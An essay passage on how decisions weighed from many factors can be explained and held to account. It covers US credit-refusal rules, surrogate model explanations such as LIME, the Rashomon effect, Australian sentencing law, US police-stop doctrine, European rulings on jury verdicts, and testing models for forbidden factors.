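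The other condition is that the grouping correctly predicts what happens when the case changes. A letter that calls the references decisive implies that the applicant would have failed without them. This is false if the theme includes the surname, because without her two real references she would still score +0.10 and get an interview. It is true if the theme contains three real references, because an applicant with the same experience, skills and objections but no references would score 1.65 − 1.70 = −0.05, and the employer would turn him down.

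Even an accurate theme leaves out detail. The applicant could have lacked any two of the six considerations under "experience" and still been given her interview, but being told that her experience was decisive doesn't tell her which parts she could have done without.

### What a US lender has to disclose

Lenders in the United States face this problem whenever they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must tell the applicant the principal reasons for the refusal or that she can ask for them. In its official guide to this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau doesn't set a number of reasons, but it considers more than four "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

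The lender isn't entirely free to choose which reasons to give. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit a factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was one, the notice has to list it, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender needn't explain how a factor hurt her. The notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so she may have to guess how it counted against her.

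The CFPB describes two acceptable ways for lenders that use a scoring system to select the reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants. These invented figures show how far an applicant fell short on six factors.

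| Factor | Points below applicants near the pass mark | Points below all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 12 | 16 |
| Existing debt | 9 | 7 |
| Length of residence | 8 | 5 |
| Income | 7 | 12 |
| Age of car | 6 | 3 |
| Time in current job | 5 | 9 |

The first method gives payment record, debt, length of residence and income as the four principal reasons. The second replaces length of residence with time in the applicant's current job. Both lists are lawful and accurate, but they could lead her to worry about different things. The lender still has far less freedom than 1,001 lists would give it, because it has to follow a method and can't pick the reasons that read best.

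The method doesn't help with ties. Without her three irrelevant advantages, the interview applicant's total is −0.05, so she is rejected. Each of the ten objections to her weighs 0.17, so removing any one would get her the interview. All ten therefore qualify equally as principal reasons. A lender with ten tied reasons could not easily follow both the rule against omitting a principal reason and the advice to stop at about four.

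Four reasons would still be useful to her, since she would have to overcome only one of them. They would be less useful to an applicant with the same objections but only six advantages, whose total is −0.80. If he overcame all four listed objections, his total would rise to −0.12 and he would be refused again. The comment does not require that correcting the listed factors be enough to reverse the refusal.

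The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The summary at the head of the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists changes concerning discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, but none to the duty to give reasons. One change removed the "effects test", under which a policy that fell more heavily on a protected group could count as discrimination even if this was unintended. A notice that gives four reasons for one refusal can't show whether a policy falls more heavily on a protected group.

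*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, Colorado will instead require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and to let them correct mistakes. Banks can't leave awkward items off such a list. But a customer who sees 24 pieces of data without their weights still doesn't know which ones mattered.

### Explaining one model with another

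In these examples, anyone with the scores can check a summary against them. A neural network has no such table of scores, and people often explain its decisions by building a second, simpler model. LIME, a widely used tool of this kind, produces a weighted sum that imitates the network's decisions in cases close to the applicant's, then reports the weights as the explanation.

Babic and Cohen (2023) object in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* that such an explanation describes the second model and not the one that made the decision. The two models must sometimes disagree, or the second would be a copy of the first. In their invented example, a law school uses a small neural network to admit or reject applicants based on their college grades and admission test scores. A straight line that matches the network well for average applicants implies that those with a test score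 of 175 need a grade average of only about 3.0, when the network requires at least 3.4. A rejected student with that score could raise their grades to meet the line's target and be rejected again.

The tool can draw a separate line for each applicant, but then the explanations conflict. In the same example, the first line would have admitted a student whom the network rejected, so a second line is needed to explain her rejection. That second line would have admitted other students whom the network rejected. Students who compared their letters would notice the conflict.

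Babic and Cohen compare the tool to a court clerk. A prisoner asks the clerk why the judge refused him parole. She looks through the morning's decisions, finds that everyone who got parole had earned a school diploma in prison, and tells him he was refused because he had not. That reason fits the data, but so might volunteering, good behaviour or a blue T-shirt, and she has no evidence that the judge cared about any of them.

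Babic and Cohen report Gillian Hadfield's view that people are owed a justification. If a bank's model rejects someone whose credit score and income are both low, the bank may cite either as a legitimate ground, whether or not it affected the model's decision. Babic and Cohen reply with an example of two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but tells the other that the gap between them had grown too wide. Both are good reasons to slow down. But the next time they meet thick cloud, the leader will slow down when the pilot behind doesn't expect it, and they may collide.

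The stated reason fails here because it leads to the wrong prediction for the next case, as the "references" theme with a surname in it did. The US credit rule fits Babic and Cohen's position, since it requires lenders to report the factors they actually scored, not just any respectable factors.

A simplification can still be true of the thing it simplifies, so the objection is weaker than it seems. Physicists treat the molecules of a gas as points that don't attract one another. No gas is like that, but the model predicts the pressure of real gases well under ordinary conditions, and we still count it as a description of them. Similarly, the straight line in the law school example is a good guide to how the network treats applicants near the average. The student with 175 is misled because nobody told her the range in which the line is accurate.

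So an explanation that comes from a second model can still be acceptable, but it has to predict what the first model would do over a range of cases that includes the applicant's. We can test this without looking inside the network. If a letter tells a man that he would have got the loan with 10% more income, the bank can raise his income by 10% on the form and run the original model again to see whether it approves him.

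Existing tools may not meet this standard. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a way to tell useful simplifications from deceptive ones and applies it to two leading kinds of explanation, one that ranks factors by importance and one that describes a change that would have reversed the outcome. Both fall short, though Sullivan suggests how to improve them.

Babic and Cohen propose using models simple enough to read directly where these are accurate enough. This would rule out the clerk's kind of mistake, but summarising many factors would still be difficult. The employer's scoring is already as simple as a model can be, and a letter with four reasons still omits 71% of the case in the applicant's favour. Babic and Cohen concede a version of this point when they write that an applicant who had to enter 10,000 values into a transparent formula would get little guidance from it.

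In their later *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give explanation a smaller role. They argue that people can trust a reliable model whose results are ethically justified even if nobody can explain it, as they trust paracetamol without fully knowing how it works. Understanding a model isn't sufficient for trust either. They imagine a transparent formula for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it marks down patients who drive red sports cars, and anyone who understood it would trust it less. Their argument supports using a model without an explanation, but it doesn't justify giving an inaccurate one.

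### Equally accurate models, different reasons

The reasons reported for similar decisions can differ even when each set of reasons accurately describes the model behind it. Suppose nearly every applicant with two years in the trade also knows its terms. One scoring model gives 0.30 for the two years and nothing for knowing the terms, and another does the reverse. The two models agree on almost everyone and are about equally accurate. An employer using the first would truthfully tell an applicant with both that her experience counted, and an employer using the second would tell her that her knowledge did. The models disagree only about applicants who have one without the other, such as a newcomer who learned the terms from books.

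This is an instance of the Rashomon effect, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. According to *Can we Agree?* (2023), Leo Breiman introduced the idea to statistics in 2001. A "Rashomon set" contains all the models for a task whose error is below a chosen threshold.

The effect also appears in real data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports a comparison of the ten best-performing models on each of 81 datasets, in which the models ranked the importance of some features very differently. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a systematic review, describes studies in which models of similar accuracy often gave conflicting scores to the same features.

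Models can disagree about rankings without affecting any particular person, so it is more relevant to compare models that reach the same decision about the same case. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures what fraction of their most important features such models share. If one model refuses a loan mainly because of payment record, debt, income and residence, and another mainly because of payment record, debt, job and car, the fraction is one half. A low fraction is evidence that the models decide on different grounds, but not proof, because the importance scores come from an explanation method applied afterwards, which has the weaknesses that Babic and Cohen describe.

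A reason in a refusal letter is therefore a fact about one lender's model. It doesn't show that people who move house often are worse at repaying loans, and staying put might raise the applicant's score with this lender but not with the next. If several models predict equally well, the lender can use the one whose main factors are easiest to defend. The letters would be accurate, since those factors would determine the model's decisions, but a respectable factor may predict well only because it is correlated with one that the lender would not want to name.

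## What do courts accept from people who weigh everything together?

Courts accept holistic judgment from sentencing judges, police officers and juries, but require different explanations from each. An Australian judge passing sentence must discuss all the factors that matter but need not put a number on each. A US police officer who stops someone must name the facts behind the suspicion. A jury may give a verdict without explaining it. By contrast, a US lender that refuses credit must identify a few principal reasons.

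### A table of sentences by weight

In 1999 the Court of Criminal Appeal of New South Wales heard a prosecution appeal against the sentences of two men, Wong and Leung, who had helped to import 9.356 kilograms of pure heroin. The court raised both sentences from 12 years to 14. Four of its five judges also published a table to guide the sentencing of couriers and other minor participants. The suggested sentences rose with the weight of the drug, from 5–7 years for 2–200 grams to 10–15 years for 3.5–10 kilograms. The judges said the table did not apply to Wong and Leung because they were major participants.

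In *Wong v The Queen* (2001), Australia's highest court, the High Court, set the longer sentences aside and sent the cases back. Three of the six judges, Gaudron, Gummow and Hayne, objected in joint reasons to making the weight of the drugs the chief factor. Many people who help to import drugs don't know how much they are handling. A judge may learn more about an offender's guilt from what he knew and what reward he expected.

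They also objected to reaching a sentence by adding set amounts to a starting figure and subtracting others. A guilty plea, remorse and help to the police often go together, so a separate discount for each can reward the same thing three times. The same problem arose with the applicant whose two years of experience appeared as three separate advantages. The three judges wanted the sentencing judge to consider all the factors together and arrive at one sentence. They called this "instinctive synthesis", a phrase from a 1975 judgment from Victoria.

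Chief Justice Gleeson would have dismissed the appeals, because nobody had shown that the information behind the longer sentences was wrong. He too thought the table risky, since federal law listed many factors for judges to consider. But he stressed that a sentence should depend "as little as possible upon the identity of the judge". This is a reasonable worry about experts who weigh everything together, since Slovic's two stockbrokers rated the same companies very differently. The judges who wrote the joint reasons answered that equal justice also requires different sentences for cases that differ in relevant ways, and that a judge can't learn from a table of results which differences are relevant.

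### Fifteen years, less a third, less a quarter

The High Court of Australia returned to the dispute four years later in *Markarian v The Queen* (2005). Anthony Markarian, a heroin addict, had worked for about five months as a driver for a dealer, Vincent Caccamo, who paid him in heroin. Markarian was on parole at the time. He pleaded guilty to taking part in the supply of 415 grams and asked the court to take four other offences into account. The trial judge sentenced him to two and a half years.

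The prosecution appealed, and Justice Hulme, writing for the Court of Criminal Appeal, complained that the trial judge seemed to have plucked his starting figure of three and a half years out of the air. Hulme asked why it should not have been five, seven or ten, and set out his own reasoning in steps.

| Step | Years |
|---|---|
| Maximum sentence for supplying less than 250 grams | 15 |
| Less one third, mainly for Markarian's lesser role | 10 |
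| Less 25% for pleading guilty | 7.5 |
| Plus 18 months to two years for the other offences | 9 to 9.5 |
| Sentence imposed | 8 |

Hulme did not explain the last step, which reduced the sentence from 9 or 9.5 years to 8. He mentioned Markarian's efforts to give up drugs and the strain of facing sentence twice, but Justice McHugh of the High Court could not work out how Hulme had arrived at 8.

The earlier steps are also less exact than they look. The maximum for 415 grams was 20 years, but Hulme started from the maximum for the category below. The same steps from 20 years would have given 11.5 to 12 years. The order matters too, because adding the time for the other offences before taking off the 25% would have given 8.6 to 9 years instead of 9 to 9.5.

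The High Court unanimously allowed Markarian's appeal. Four judges explained in joint reasons that a maximum sentence is a yardstick for comparing a case with the worst possible one. Hulme had just deducted from the maximum, without describing what a worst case would look like. He had also assumed that a case involving more than 250 grams is always worse than one involving less. The judges gave the counterexample of someone who supplies a small amount to addict an infant.

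The four judges declined to make instinctive synthesis a universal rule. Where only a few factors matter, some arithmetic may make the judge's sentence easier to understand. A judge may also state how much a guilty plea reduced the sentence. McHugh justified this exception on the ground that the discount is an incentive to plead guilty and doesn't measure what the offender deserves. An incentive works only on people who know about it, so it makes sense to publish the size of the discount. The court's own short summary, High Court of Australia (2005), is less qualified and describes instinctive synthesis as the approach a majority preferred.

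### What the judge must still explain

The joint reasons in *Markarian* warn against taking "instinctive" to mean that judges needn't explain themselves. Victims, the parties, appeal courts and the public all need reasoning they can follow. On McHugh's account, the judge identifies every relevant factor, discusses its significance, and only then chooses a sentence. The judge can say which factors were critical or made the case more serious than other cases, and give some idea of their relative weight.

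A judge sentencing Markarian in this way might write that driving for a dealer for five months while on parole was serious, that his role was well below the dealer's, that he was an addict paid in heroin, and that he had made real progress since. A reader could dispute each factor and whether it should raise or lower the sentence, but could not tell how many months it was worth. On McHugh's view, there may be no such number.

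An appeal against a sentence can succeed even when the judge gave no arithmetic to check. Under a High Court decision of 1936, *House v The King*, the appeal court first looks for a specific error. The judge may have applied a wrong principle, mistaken the facts, considered something irrelevant or overlooked something relevant. If the court finds no such error in the reasons, it may still infer one from a sentence that is plainly unjust. Lawyers call this manifest excess, or manifest inadequacy if the sentence is too light.

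Appeal judges may not intervene merely because they would have chosen a different sentence. The High Court holds that there is no single correct sentence. According to the joint reasons in *Wong*, even a marked difference from other sentences doesn't justify intervening unless the appeal judges conclude that the sentencing judge must have misapplied some principle, though they can't see where.

This part of the appeal depends on comparing sentences. *The Jurisprudence of the High Court of Australia on Sentencing* (2023) recounts a judge's observation that the emphasis on consistency pushed criminal courts to examine sentences in similar cases more carefully. Between July 1995 and December 2001, New South Wales courts sentenced 22 people for the same offence as Markarian's. The longest sentence was eight years, which two of them received. Hulme also gave Markarian, a driver, eight years. Caccamo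 received the same sentence, although he ran the business and would have received 15 years if he had not helped the police.

### Does the method hide mistakes?

Justice Kirby agreed that Markarian's appeal should succeed but rejected the talk of instinct. He pointed out that Markarian won because Hulme had written down his steps. If Hulme had said only that the first sentence was far too low and that his own synthesis led to eight years, the High Court would probably never have heard the case. The joint reasons partly support him, because the four judges said they would call a state appeal court's sentence manifestly excessive only in a very exceptional case, and they rejected that ground of Markarian's appeal despite the comparison with Caccamo.

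Kirby also noted that, in a 1990 judgment, judges in Victoria had argued against sentencing in stages by pointing out that a sentence explained step by step would be easier to appeal. Kirby thought this was a reason to use stages, since a mistake harms a prisoner just as much when nobody can find it.

McHugh answered that arithmetic creates the errors it reveals. He argued that the starting figure is an instinctive judgment about part of the case, and that every later adjustment is another chance to go wrong. He also thought that people give too much weight to the one or two factors they start from. More steps do mean more numbers that could be mistaken, but the final error need not grow with them, because numbers that are too high can offset others that are too low. The evidence that simple sums often predict better than experts does not settle the matter either, because a criminal sentence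 is not a prediction that later events can prove wrong.

Kirby's objection is stronger on detecting mistakes than on accuracy. Suppose any sentence between three and five years would be acceptable in some case, and a judge gives four years instead of three and a half because she dislikes the offender's accent. She won't mention the accent, and four years is within the range, so neither ground of appeal will expose the mistake. But requiring numbers wouldn't necessarily expose it either, because she could attribute the extra six months to a legitimate factor, such as the seriousness of the offence.

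Australian law has moved back and forth since *Wong*. In *Regina v Dale Shane Whyte* (2002), the NSW Court of Criminal Appeal held that *Wong* did not require it to abandon its earlier guideline judgments, and noted that it had since received a new statutory power. Victoria gave its own Court of Appeal power to issue guideline judgments from July 2004, according to *Judicial Guideline Judgments in New South Wales* (2004). The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Sentencing guidelines*, written for judges, contrasts the table in *Wong* with a burglary guideline, approved in the joint reasons in *Wong*, that lists relevant factors without numbers.

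Parliaments have also prescribed numbers. New South Wales introduced standard non-parole periods, the minimum time an offender in a typical case should spend in prison, and Kirby thought these forced judges to work in stages. In *Muldrock v The Queen* (2011), the High Court disagreed and held that a judge should treat the standard period as one more guide within a single weighing. The academic argument has continued too. *Sentencing* (2015), an article in a University of New South Wales law journal, has the subtitle "From Vagueness to Arbitrariness".

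### A detective who thought two men didn't look right

Police officers judge by many cues in seconds, often with nobody else present. US courts require them to name the cues afterwards.

The leading case, *Terry v. Ohio*, began in Cleveland on 31 October 1963. According to Citizendium's encyclopedia article on the case, the detective Martin McFadden noticed John Terry and Richard Chilton on a street corner and watched them walk one at a time past a shop window about a dozen times, then talk to a third man. Suspecting that they were planning a robbery, McFadden went up to them, patted the outside of Terry's clothes and found a pistol. Terry was convicted of carrying a concealed weapon, and argued that the search breached the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures.

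The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1968 by eight votes to one. It allowed a brief stop on less evidence than an arrest requires, and a pat-down if the officer reasonably suspects that the person is armed. But the officer needs more than a hunch, and must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that, together with the inferences an experienced officer could draw from them, make the suspicion reasonable. Chief Justice Warren described what McFadden saw as a series of acts, each perhaps innocent in itself, that together called for investigation.

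McFadden could not say what first drew his attention to the two men, but testified that they "didn't look right" to him. The justices didn't hold this against him, because by the time he approached the men he had seen plenty that he could describe. An officer may therefore choose whom to watch by intuition, but he needs reasons he can describe before he stops them.

Justice Douglas, who dissented, thought the decision gave the police more power than a judge, because a judge could authorise a search only with probable cause, which requires stronger evidence. Courts later extended the rule to drivers.

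### Ten small facts on a desert road

The Supreme Court explained how to combine weak cues in *United States v. Arvizu* (2002). In January 1998, a Border Patrol agent in Arizona stopped Ralph Arvizu's minivan on an unpaved road that smugglers took to avoid a checkpoint. The van had appeared around the time the agents changed shifts. Arvizu slowed sharply when he saw the agent, sat stiffly and did not look at him. The children in the back had their knees unusually high, as if their feet were resting on something, and they waved in an odd, mechanical way for several minutes. The agent found more than 100 pounds of marijuana.

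The trial judge relied on ten factors. The appeal court considered them one by one and gave seven little or no weight, mostly because each had an innocent explanation. It found the other three insufficient and ruled the stop unlawful. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that *Terry* rules out "divide-and-conquer analysis", and that a suspicion can be reasonable even if every fact behind it might be innocent.

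Probability supports him up to a point. Suppose one driver in a hundred on that road is a smuggler, and each of seven cues is one and a half times as common among smugglers as among other drivers. A single cue raises the chance that a driver is a smuggler from 1% to only about 1.5%. If the cues are independent, all seven raise it to about 15%. An appeal court that discarded each cue for being weak would throw away most of the evidence.

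The result depends heavily on whether the cues are independent, though. Slowing down, sitting stiffly and looking away could all reflect the nervousness that many people feel near the police. If these three count as one cue, the chance is only about 7%. The Supreme Court's instruction to consider the whole picture doesn't include a way to notice such overlaps, and neither figure settles how much suspicion is enough.

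The appeal court had worried that without limits on which factors count, drivers and officers couldn't predict when a stop would be lawful. Justice Marshall had made a sharper version of this point in his 1989 dissent in *United States v. Sokolow*, a case about an airline passenger whom agents suspected of carrying drugs. He listed earlier cases in which the authorities had, between them, found it suspicious that a passenger left the plane first, last or in the middle, and that a passenger was nervous or too calm.

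A cue can legitimately change its meaning from one case to another. In Rehnquist's example, slowing down at the sight of a police car is unremarkable on a busy San Francisco highway but unusual on a remote road in Arizona. Dancy says something must explain such a difference in weight, and here the difference between the places explains it. Nothing comparable seems to explain why leaving a plane first and leaving it last should both be suspicious. Requiring officers to name their cues is of limited use if courts accept almost any cue.

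The rule also lets an officer give reasons that didn't motivate him. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that an officer who has seen a traffic offence may stop the driver, whatever the officer's real motive. The test in *Terry* is similar, since it depends on whether the facts would have justified the stop to a reasonable person. The law thus requires a reason that justifies the stop, but that reason need not be part of what caused the officer to make it.

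Patterns across many stops can reveal problems that are hidden in one officer's account. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal trial judge, Shira Scheindlin, examined the records of 4.4 million stops by New York police, in which officers gave their reasons by ticking boxes such as "furtive movements". 88% of the stops led to no arrest or summons, and officers found a weapon in 1.5% of frisks. She ruled that the city had violated the constitutional rights of the people stopped, including their right to equal treatment.

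In *District of Columbia v. Wesby* (2018), the Supreme Court nevertheless extended the reasoning of *Arvizu* from brief stops to arrests. Police had arrested 21 people at a party in a house that the guests had no right to use, and the court again criticised judges for considering the officers' facts one at a time.

### A verdict with four answers

Juries in many countries give no reasons for their verdicts. Belgian law used to require that jurors be told, before they deliberated, that they did not have to explain how they reached their conclusion. They only had to ask themselves whether they were inwardly convinced.

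In 2004 a jury in Liège convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering a Belgian politician, André Cools, and of attempting to murder Cools's partner. He received 20 years in prison. The court had put 32 questions to the jury about him and seven other defendants. Four asked whether Taxquet was guilty of the murder and the attempted murder, and whether he had planned each one. The jury answered yes to all four.

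Taxquet complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he could not tell why the jury had convicted him. A panel of the court agreed in 2009, and the case went to its Grand Chamber, which gives the court's most authoritative rulings. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), the Grand Chamber held that the right to a fair trial does not require jurors to give reasons. But the accused and the public must still be able to understand the verdict, so other safeguards have to make up for the lack of reasons. These can include guidance from the presiding judge on the law and the evidence, precise questions to the jury, and the possibility of appeal.

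Taxquet's trial had too few safeguards to let him understand why the jury convicted him. The indictment described the evidence but did not show which parts of it counted against him. The four questions put to the jury about him had the same form as those about the other defendants and referred to no specific facts. He could appeal only on points of law. The Grand Chamber unanimously found that Belgium had violated his right to a fair trial.

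More detailed questions would have helped him. If the jury had answered yes to whether he had recruited the gunmen and no to whether he had supplied the gun, he would have known what it believed, though not which witness had persuaded it.

Belgium changed its law at the end of 2009, after the panel's decision, and now requires the main reasons for a jury's verdict. France introduced a similar requirement in 2011. The European court did not go as far. In *Lhermitte v Belgium* (2016), a mother who had killed her five children argued that the jury should have explained why it held her responsible, because the psychiatrists at her trial had concluded that she could not control her actions. By ten votes to seven, the Grand Chamber found no violation. The majority relied on how the trial had examined her responsibility and on the reasons the trial court gave for her sentence.

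The seven dissenting judges thought the jury should have explained why it rejected the experts' unanimous opinion. Their objection is hard to answer, because when one issue decides a case, the accused can see what the jury concluded about it but can't learn why from the safeguards before the verdict.

### Three demands, and what each can catch

The three settings differ in what the decision-maker must explain and in who checks it.

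| | Australian sentencing | US police stops | European rules on juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the decision-maker must state | The relevant factors, their significance and the sentence | The facts behind the suspicion | The verdict, or answers to the court's questions |
| Whether weights are necessary | Some indication in words, but no figure for each factor | No | No |
| How others check the decision | They look for errors in the reasons, then ask whether the sentence is plainly unjust | They ask whether the facts together make the suspicion reasonable | They ask whether the trial as a whole makes the verdict understandable |
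| What can escape notice | An improper influence that leaves the sentence within the usual range | A real motive behind an acceptable list of facts | Any influence in the jury room |

None of these rules requires a decisive factor, but they treat improper influences differently. An Australian judge who lets an irrelevant matter affect a sentence has made an error, even if the sentence would otherwise be acceptable. An American police officer's stop can be lawful if the facts justify it, even if his real motive was something else. A court reviewing a jury's verdict usually can't ask what influenced the jurors, because their deliberations are secret.

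The officer, who detains people for a few minutes, has to name his cues, while a jury that can send someone to prison for 20 years doesn't. This is probably because a jury decides after both sides have presented evidence and challenged each other's, under rules that exclude some kinds of information. The officer acts on his own authority, and his account may be the only thing a court can examine. The sentencing judge falls between them, since she hears both sides in public but decides the sentence herself. All three get poor feedback on whether they were right, which weakens the case for trusting their intuition under Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

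An employer should not be influenced by the fact that the applicant shares a surname with the head of department. Under the officer's rule, she could leave the surname out of her account and cite the reference. Under the sentencing rule, relying on the surname would be an error, but a reader would probably discover it only if she admitted it or the result looked extreme. A more practical remedy, similar to the safeguards around a jury, is to remove the names from the applications before anyone reads them.

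## What can accountability demand when there is no short list of reasons?

People can still demand a good deal of accountability for a decision that has no short list of reasons, mostly by testing what the decision-maker does. Anyone with access to a model can run it on the same application thousands of times and change one detail, which nobody can do with a judge or a juror. Such tests can show that a surname affects the results, but they can't give a rejected applicant a reason, so some decisions still need a person who can give one.

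### Is it fair to ask more of a machine?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that we hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because we overestimate how transparent people are. A manager who rejects a job applicant gives practical reasons, such as lack of experience. Nobody asks her to explain what happened in her brain, even though hunches she couldn't put into words may have shaped the decision.

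Zerilli and colleagues think a machine should only have to provide explanations of the same kind. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms, these explanations take the "intentional stance", which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and aims to predict its behaviour. An explanation from the "design stance", by contrast, describes how the system is built.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that some researchers go further and argue that stricter rules for algorithms may harm society if the algorithms are more accurate than the people they replace. The magazine adds that this is an important "if" in fields such as hiring and health care.

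*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a stricter standard for machines. Its main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. The software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That description is accurate, but it omits the fact engineers most needed, that one faulty sensor could bring down the plane.

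Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that we can usually inspect and change an algorithm's design more easily than a brain's. They say this control makes us more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do, so by default we should demand more transparency from algorithms. Other considerations can override this default, for example if demanding transparency would keep powerful but opaque systems out of fields where they could bring a breakthrough. They also mention, without developing the point, that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy.

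An investigator could name the faulty part that caused the crash, but a network that decides by many weak heuristics may have no such part. Researchers can inspect all 3,200 neurons that Llama3-8B uses for subtraction and still have no short explanation of why it answered 158. Access to a system's design therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can give reasons for its decisions. The argument from control still holds, because a company that uses a model can test it beforehand, change it, or stop using it.

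Another approach is to ask the same questions of machines and people. Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, written on behalf of a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, recommend a similar standard for both, at least for the present. They want an explanation to answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
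- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

Someone who can run a model on altered cases can answer much of this without understanding its inner workings. But explanations take time and effort, and Doshi-Velez and Kortz find that society demands one only when the decision affects somebody else, there is some use in knowing whether it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect an error. The last condition is a problem when a bias is small and spread over many cases, because each decision looks ordinary and nobody has grounds for suspicion.

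### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Stated reasons can matter even when they had no part in the decision. An employer who tells a man that she rejected him for lack of experience has made a kind of commitment. If she hires someone with less experience the next week, colleagues who know about both decisions will call her inconsistent. Most people want to avoid this, so she has a motive to make experience count from then on. Philosophers who study this effect call it mindshaping.

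Experiments on "choice blindness" give the idea some support. People choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swaps the photographs and asks them to explain their choice. Most don't notice, and they give reasons for a choice they never made. This is standard evidence that people invent their reasons. But when experimenters later offered the same faces again, people tended to choose the one they had defended. In a similar experiment with political statements, changes in attitude lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons.

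The commitment helps later applicants but comes too late for the man whose letter started it. The experiments also show that people stick to a choice they have defended, which isn't quite the same as sticking to the reason they gave for it. People seldom accuse one another of inconsistency, but this is weak evidence that they are consistent, because a rejected applicant usually sees only his own letter.

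A tool like LIME has no such effect, because its explanations aren't fed back into the network they describe. Reasoning models are a partial exception, because their written reasoning can affect the answer that follows it. But neither that reasoning nor a reprimand affects how a model assesses the next applicant unless somebody includes it in the next prompt or uses it for training.

The company that uses the model can make the commitment in the model's place. It can publish its reasons, check the model's decisions against them, and withdraw the model if they don't match. Customers, courts and newspapers can put pressure on a company in ways they can't on a model.

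Unlike a person, a model can be copied and used by many employers at once, which makes testing more urgent. Suppose that ten employers each have a one-in-five chance of rejecting a good applicant because of some personal quirk. If their quirks are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it has a fixed quirk that affects one good applicant in five, the chance is one in five. A widely used model can therefore shut someone out of a whole trade, which a single bad employer cannot do.

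### Are people owed an explanation?

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but lawyers dispute whether this is a right to an explanation. People want explanations so that they can check whether a decision was fair, change their own circumstances, or judge whether a system harms society. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that to serve these purposes, an explanation has to identify difference-makers, factors without which the decision would have been different.

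People sometimes need to know more than which factor made the difference to a decision. A bank might refuse someone a mortgage because she has no long record of loans. It might count such a record because it shows responsible use of credit, or only because it is more common among well-off people. The missing record makes the difference in both cases, but she can't judge whether the refusal was fair without knowing why the bank counts such a record.

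Taylor sees three obstacles to a right to explanation. It may be impossible to find which factors made the difference in a complex system. Asking a machine for its reasons may make no more sense than asking a tree why it dropped a branch on a car. And the right would force banks, hospitals and governments to reveal far more about their decisions than bank managers ever had to.

Relying on many weak heuristics adds to these obstacles. Taylor is concerned that difference-makers may be hidden, but for the applicant with fourteen small advantages, no single advantage made the difference, even though every number was known.

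Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, we can object to it without knowing how it does so. Taylor acknowledges that it's unclear how well this would serve each of the purposes people have in demanding explanations. It would probably help most with fairness between groups and least with telling someone what to change before applying again.

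Babic and colleagues also regard explanation as neither necessary nor sufficient, and argue that people have a right to a justification instead. They imagine 100 patients waiting for kidneys, of whom 50 are White, in their fifties and in poor health, and 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. An algorithm puts all the White patients first, and Tom, a Black patient, is 57th. An accurate account of the algorithm would not make this order acceptable. A hospital could say that it had drawn lots, but Babic and colleagues doubt that hospitals should ordinarily allocate organs by lottery.

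The example shows that an explanation can fail to justify a decision. A justification can also leave out something that an explanation would include. If the shared surname is the applicant's only irrelevant advantage, the employer can justify the interview without citing it. Someone who saw only that justification would not learn that the employer adds points for a shared surname, and those points could decide the next applicant's case.

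Other philosophers hold that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation, because what matters is getting more decisions right. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, replies that better outcomes require explanation too, because in important decisions a person usually decides what to do with the system's output and has to know when to rely on it.

Buijsman describes a 2023 experiment in which people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. People also commonly rely too much on a system. In a 2022 experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates, and those who worked with an 85% accurate system spent less time on the task and did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate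 one.

It is less clear that explanations would help. Buijsman accepts that common explanation tools have improved people's results little or not at all, and suggests this is because the tools don't make the systems easier to understand. In a few studies, including one from 2025, people relied on a system less blindly when it gave explanations designed to make its answers easy to check. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results in practice than an explainable one, there is no argument from outcomes against using the opaque one.

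### Showing that a forbidden factor makes almost no difference

The simplest demand is that a factor such as race, or a family connection with the head of department, should not influence the decision. To test this, an auditor can change only the name on a résumé, run the model many times on each version, and compare the acceptance rates.

A model that answers partly at random will show some difference by luck alone, so the auditor has to work out how many runs she needs. A standard approximation is

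n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

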